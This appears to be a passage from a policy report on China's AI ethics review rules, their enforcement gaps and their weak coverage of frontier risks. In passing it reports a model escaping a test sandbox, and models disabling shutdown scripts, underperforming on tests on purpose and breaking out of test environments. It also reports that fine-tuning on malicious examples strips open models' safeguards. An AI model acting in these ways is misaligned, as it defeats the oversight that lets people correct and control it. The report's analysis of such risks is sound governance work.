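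The rules give the public no comparable access. Zhong Lun described the register as a tool for regulators, and it was still under development in 2023. Article 30 of the AI Measures requires MOST and the other ministries to share registration data with one another, but no article requires them to publish it. Under the 2023 Measures, the review system and its procedures should be public, which would let an outsider learn how a committee works but not what it decided. Committee members must keep confidential any undisclosed information they see.

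Even officials may get an incomplete picture from the register. Organisations enter a listed project only after approving it, so a project that the committee refuses may be recorded only in the committee's annual report. Projects that are not on the list don't have to be entered.

American review boards don't usually publish their decisions either, but the federal office that oversees them posts letters about institutions that have broken the rules. These letters give outsiders some idea of what goes wrong.

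CSET, Concordia AI, SESEC and Geopolitechs name no AI project that a Chinese ethics committee has refused or suspended, and no company that the authorities have punished for avoiding a review. Such cases may still have occurred. A company would normally keep a refusal private, and a team that changed its plan after the chair raised concerns informally might never receive a formal refusal. The AI Measures have also been in force only since the spring of 2026.

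Serious punishments should be easier to find, since the science law requires the department to announce them. If several years pass without an announced punishment involving AI, it will be reasonable to suspect that the authorities rarely punish serious breaches. For now, outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers are stopping bad projects or approving everything.

### The first eight months

MIIT's pilot programme, which ran from 1 June to 30 November 2026, was the best chance so far to see the rules in use. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* gives the most detailed account of the plan. Each participating province nominated one or two cities. These cities were to set up committees and service centres, carry out reviews and build a database of risk cases. The programme was also meant to produce more than five standards. Provincial authorities had to arrange at least three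 expert re-examinations and use what they learned to help update the re-examination list.

Three cases is a low target for six months, but we would learn more about the panels from even three real ones than from the articles. MIIT said on 26 August that it was organising reviews in several cities (姜, 2026, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*, Beijing News). This confirms that work was under way, but not what any committee decided. The cities' final reports go to MIIT, and SESEC's account of the plan mentions no duty to publish them.

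The incentives in the pilot may also affect what the reports contain. MIIT promised the best-performing regions publicity, favourable policies and funding. A city can easily count its new committees and standards, but may be less willing to report that it delayed a local company's product. If the reports become public, the number of projects that committees refused or sent back would be more informative than the number they reviewed.

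According to Concordia AI, CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute are planning standards for risk assessment, committees, service centres, review procedures and the skills that reviewers need. Concordia AI expects these details to determine how much the AI Measures achieve. CAICT is also preparing its own service centre, which would review projects and advise companies. MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reported that the centre was still in preparation in August, with work due to speed up in the second half of the year.

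An institute that knows the technology could be a better reviewer than a small company's own staff. But CAICT would help write the standards, advise companies on how to meet them and judge whether they had done so, all under the ministry that promotes the industry. The AI Measures bar a centre from re-examining its own reviews, but not from reviewing a project it has advised on. In 2022, Sheehan similarly warned that CAICT's certificates for trustworthy AI could turn into "bureaucratic rent seeking".

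The newest institution is the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics, which is separate from the national committee and was founded at Fudan University in Shanghai on 27 November 2026. According to 温 and 樊's *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立* (2026), the 2022 Opinions had called for such a society, and it is supervised by the China Association for Science and Technology, one of the ten bodies that issued the AI Measures. Its first president is Mei Hong, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The society will work on norms and standards, give professional advice and provide training, according to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026). Neither account mentions any power to inspect committees or hear complaints. Members join voluntarily, but because of the official supervision, the society is unlikely to criticize the ministries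 bluntly.

### Box-ticking and the shortage of reviewers

Some of the criticism comes from inside the system. In slides from April 2025, CCID lists "formalistic" ethics review, meaning review done only as a formality, among the causes of the risk that people lose control of AI. Its example is a review that overlooks how reliance on AI can weaken people's ability to think and decide for themselves. CCID advises MIIT on its ethics rules and sells compliance advice to companies, so it has reason to know how reviews work, but the slides give no figures or cases. They also predate the AI Measures by a year, so they cannot show whether the new rules have helped.

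Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said at the new society's first conference that ethics lacks action, not consensus. She argued that principles are hard to apply because they come without concrete measures, according to *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (刘, 2026). She wanted companies, social groups and citizens to share the work of governance, while the government concentrated on what nobody should be allowed to do.

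Wei Yiming, who chairs an expert committee on ethics for the industrial and information technology sector, has a more technical answer. He wants to turn ethical principles into indicators that engineers can measure, according to *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026). Indicators would make it easier for outsiders to check a committee's work and harder for a company to call a system controllable without testing it. They would help less with CCID's example, because people's ability to think for themselves is hard to measure. A committee with a long list of indicators might even spend less time on such questions.

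The evidence of a shortage of qualified reviewers is only indirect. The AI Measures call for more training and for extra help with reviews for small companies, CAICT and its partner plan a standard on reviewers' skills, and the new society's tasks include training. This suggests that officials see a shortage, but none of these sources includes an estimate of how many competent reviewers China has or needs. Service centres could help by letting many small companies share specialists. The centres would also make the first decision instead of the developer, although the developer would still be their client.

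Not everyone wants stricter enforcement. Liang Zheng, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Zhu that AI needs a regulatory environment that encourages innovation and accepts failure. He supports closer oversight where the risks are greater, which is compatible with strict panels for a short list of dangerous projects and lighter review for the rest. But that arrangement depends on developers classifying their projects correctly, and under the present rules their own committees decide the classification.

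## Does the review reach the risks of the most capable AI systems?

Most of the projects discussed so far could hurt people in fairly familiar ways, such as a lorry hitting someone or a chatbot manipulating its users. The most capable general-purpose models pose larger dangers, which researchers call frontier AI risks. Such a model could help someone attack a power grid or develop a biological weapon, or its operators could lose control of it.

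In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the sandbox (a sealed test environment) of the British AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Yet neither the six criteria for AI ethics review nor the re-examination list names any frontier risk, so a committee that wanted to address one would have to rely on more general wording.

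### Concordia AI's view, 2023 to 2026

Concordia AI was cautiously hopeful at first. Its late 2023 newsletter *AI Safety in China #4* suggested that ethics review "may develop into an important tool for AI safety and governance". The 2023 Measures were detailed, which would help enforcement. They also required review while a system was still being developed, which was unusual among Chinese AI rules, and the entry on highly autonomous decision systems could cover a broad range of AI. But the importance of ethics review would depend on how strictly the authorities enforced it.

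In the same issue, Concordia AI noted that China's algorithm registration and security reviews did not focus on frontier safety. For example, under a draft standard for generative AI, developers would have to check 4,000 items of training data by hand, at least 96% of which must pass, and test the model with 1,000 questions. The 31 risks they would have to look for included content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination and breaches of commercial rules. Concordia AI thought officials could later apply these methods to frontier risks if they saw a need.

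Its comment on the 2026 AI Measures, in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, was much shorter. It found the final version largely in line with the draft and expected the impact to depend on the details of implementation. It did not repeat the suggestion that ethics review might become an important tool for AI safety, but a brief newsletter item is weak evidence of a change of mind. Both assessments rest on the text of the rules. Still, the list gained no wording on frontier risks in the two and a half years between the two sets of rules.

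Officials had heard proposals for such wording. Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, two professors on MOST's expert committee for AI governance, joined 22 others in writing a 2023 article on the risks of advanced AI. Concordia AI reported at the time that the article urged governments to register frontier systems and evaluate them for dangerous capabilities. The 2026 list includes neither measure.

### A model that can hack and help design a virus

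Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and plans to sell it as an assistant for programmers and biologists. The model can move through a computer network for days with almost no human help, and it can suggest how to make a biological virus more dangerous. No known decision deals with such a model, so what follows is a reading of the text, and a committee might read it differently.

The project almost certainly needs a review, because the AI Measures cover development that may raise ethical risks for life and health or for public order. Both an epidemic and the collapse of a hospital's computer system would fall within those risks. The Measures do not exempt general-purpose systems. CADE's *China introduces trial ethics rules for AI research and development* paraphrases part of the condition for review as risks to "public safety", which fits the example even better but is looser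 than the Chinese wording.

The committee is less certain to hear about the danger. The company applies before the work begins, when it can describe the training data and the planned tests but cannot be sure what the model will be able to do. It must assess the risks of the expected application, in this case programming and biology, but not those of misuse. No article requires the company to test whether the model can break into networks or help make a pathogen.

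The committee may get a second chance to act during training. If the engineers discover that the model can hack, the project leader must report the change in risk, and the committee can suspend the work. But the engineers may not discover this unless they test for it.

Controllability and trustworthiness is the most relevant of the six criteria, but it would cover only part of the danger. A committee applying it would ask whether users can step in and stop the model, and what the company would do in an emergency. A model that did not shut down when ordered to should fail, but one that followed a criminal's instructions could pass, because the criterion is about whether the user can control the system.

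The committee would have to assess misuse under the human well-being criterion, which requires a project's benefits to justify its risks. This criterion is broad enough to cover an epidemic, but members would have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of catastrophe, and the rules set no threshold for when that chance is too high. The logs required for accountability could help investigators after an attack but wouldn't prevent one.

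The model fits the re-examination list poorly. It does not merge human and machine. It might be able to mobilise public opinion, as any popular chatbot might, but then the panel would be reviewing it for a reason unrelated to viruses or hacking, and registration with the CAC could exempt it anyway. The remaining entry covers highly autonomous systems for automated decisions in settings with risks to safety or health. A model that attacks networks on its own is certainly autonomous, but the company intended it for ordinary office and laboratory work. The biological danger fits this entry even less well, because the model only gives advice and a person decides what to do with it.

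The longer 2023 list includes the synthesis of new species with major effects on human health or the environment. This might cover a laboratory that built the virus without covering the company that trained the model.

The AI entries depend on where people will use a system or how it influences them. They do not mention the ability to carry out cyberattacks or design pathogens, and they set no limit on a model's size or the computing power used to train it. A model that could help start an epidemic may therefore not need review by an expert panel, even though the software for a driverless mining lorry does.

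### Keeping the model in-house, or giving it away

The company might instead keep the model in-house, where its engineers use it to write code and help design its successor. It would then have nothing to register under the CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI, which apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. It would still need an ethics review, because the AI Measures apply to research and development whether or not a product follows. This is the clearest advantage of ethics review over the CAC's registration schemes.

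The advantage may be small in practice. Without public users, the entry on public opinion would hardly apply. The entry on autonomous systems would apply only if the company's committee decided that its internal network was a setting with safety risks for such work. Otherwise, no government-appointed expert would see the project. The more capable model that the AI system helped to design would be a new project, but the same committee would review it.

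Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which creates a different problem because anyone can download and alter them. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, found in 2023 that they could make such models produce harmful content by training them on just 100 malicious examples. According to Concordia AI, this took one hour on a single graphics processor, and the models remained largely useful for other tasks.

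The last review before release matters most for an open-weight model, because an ethics committee can order a company to stop a project but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The rules schedule follow-up reviews by the calendar, so a company could release a model months after the committee last looked at it. A committee could make its approval conditional on another review just before release, but the rules don't require it to.

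### Could the existing rules stretch?

MIIT and MOST could expand the re-examination list to include models that can carry out cyberattacks or assist biological design, without rewriting the rest of the AI Measures. An expert panel would then have to review such projects before they went ahead, even if the company did not plan to offer the model to the public.

Such an entry would also fit a long-standing theme in Chinese AI policy. According to MOST's announcement, the 2021 Ethical Norms included controllability among six basic requirements. They gave people the right to stop an AI system at any time and required that AI always remain under human control. In a 2024 article, Sheehan treated this call for human control as an early policy signal.

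Later documents support that interpretation. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that called on developers to keep AI under human control and noted the importance of ethics review. It also opposed the misuse of AI by terrorists, according to Concordia AI. In July 2026 Xi said in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". A committee that wanted to refuse the hacking model could easily find official language to support a refusal.

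A review committee would have more trouble finding a standard to apply. The right to stop an AI system is a good principle for a companion robot or a customer service bot, but it does not tell a reviewer how to examine a model that might behave well only because it has recognised that it is being tested. The Norms were also voluntary.

Officials have mostly justified ethics review by citing other risks. MIIT's explanation of the AI Measures gave algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes as examples. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank took loss of control more seriously in late 2025, but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. If it was right about both, misuse was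 the more urgent problem, and it is the one the controllability criterion handles worst.

### Safety or security?

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, renders it as "safety/security". An official who calls for AI *anquan* may be worried about a model that escapes human control, a foreign cyberattack or a politically unacceptable answer. The difference matters because a model could pass the *anquan* test in the 2023 draft standard by avoiding forbidden content, even if nobody had checked whether it could help make a weapon.

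China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) welcomed dialogue between China and the West on catastrophic risks, but warned against mistaking it for full agreement. It argued that important parts of the Chinese state's view of AI safety and security (*anquan*) are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". That criticism is a good reason to ask what an official *anquan* assessment tested, but it doesn't show that Chinese concern about loss of control is insincere.

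The word *anquan* also appears in the re-examination list, where its meaning affects the worked example. The entry on autonomous systems covers settings with risks to *anquan* or personal health, and English translations usually render the word as "safety". If a committee took it to mean "security" as well, the entry would be a much better fit for a model that attacks computer networks, but it would still do little about the biological danger.

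### Where China addresses frontier risks

The Chinese documents that describe frontier risks in detail come from the CAC and TC260, a standards committee that works under it. TC260 released the third version of its AI safety framework on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The first version, in 2024, raised the possibility of a future AI copying itself and competing with humans for control. The second, in 2025, added that this might follow a sudden leap in the AI's intelligence.

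TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also covers behaviour that developers have already seen. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately did worse on a test once they recognised it, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. It has a section on AI-driven cyberattacks, including attacks that an AI agent starts by itself while pursuing a legitimate goal. The preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, perhaps beyond people's ability to predict or control it.

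TC260's framework would also sort risks differently from the re-examination list, grading them by the system's setting, scale of use and level of intelligence. The model in the worked example would probably receive a high grade for intelligence even if the company described it as an office assistant.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on 10 September 2026 that the CAC had separately flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. The CAC's joint guidelines on AI agents, issued in May, require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and leave the final decision over an agent's autonomous choices with the user.

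These measures are not a licensing system for dangerous models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) said that the second version of TC260's framework was not binding, though it might preview future standards and regulations. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the CAC, said that regular professional testing of models' safeguards was still missing. In the same report, Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped to write the third version, described a combination of self-assessment by companies, checks by third parties and spot checks by regulators. For a project that is not on the list, ethics review usually goes no further than self-assessment.

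TC260's plans for new standards are narrower than its list of dangers. Zhou Bowen, who chairs its AI safety working group, called in March 2026 for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The six priorities that TC260 published a few days later included agent safety and safeguards for AI systems, but had no separate item on biological misuse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

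This work and ethics review are linked mostly through the institutions involved in both. The CAC co-issued the August 2025 draft of the AI Measures, and its registration schemes can replace the expert panel for some listed projects. Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair of TC260's working group, and CAICT is helping to plan the standards for ethics review. But neither the six review criteria nor the re-examination list uses the framework's risk categories, and the framework's preface and five governing principles do not mention ethics review.

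CAICT could create a closer link by including tests for cyber and biological capabilities in its planned standard on ethics risk assessment. MIIT and MOST could do the same by adopting the framework's grades for their list. For now, an in-house committee may consult the framework, but no rule requires it to do so before approving the hacking model.
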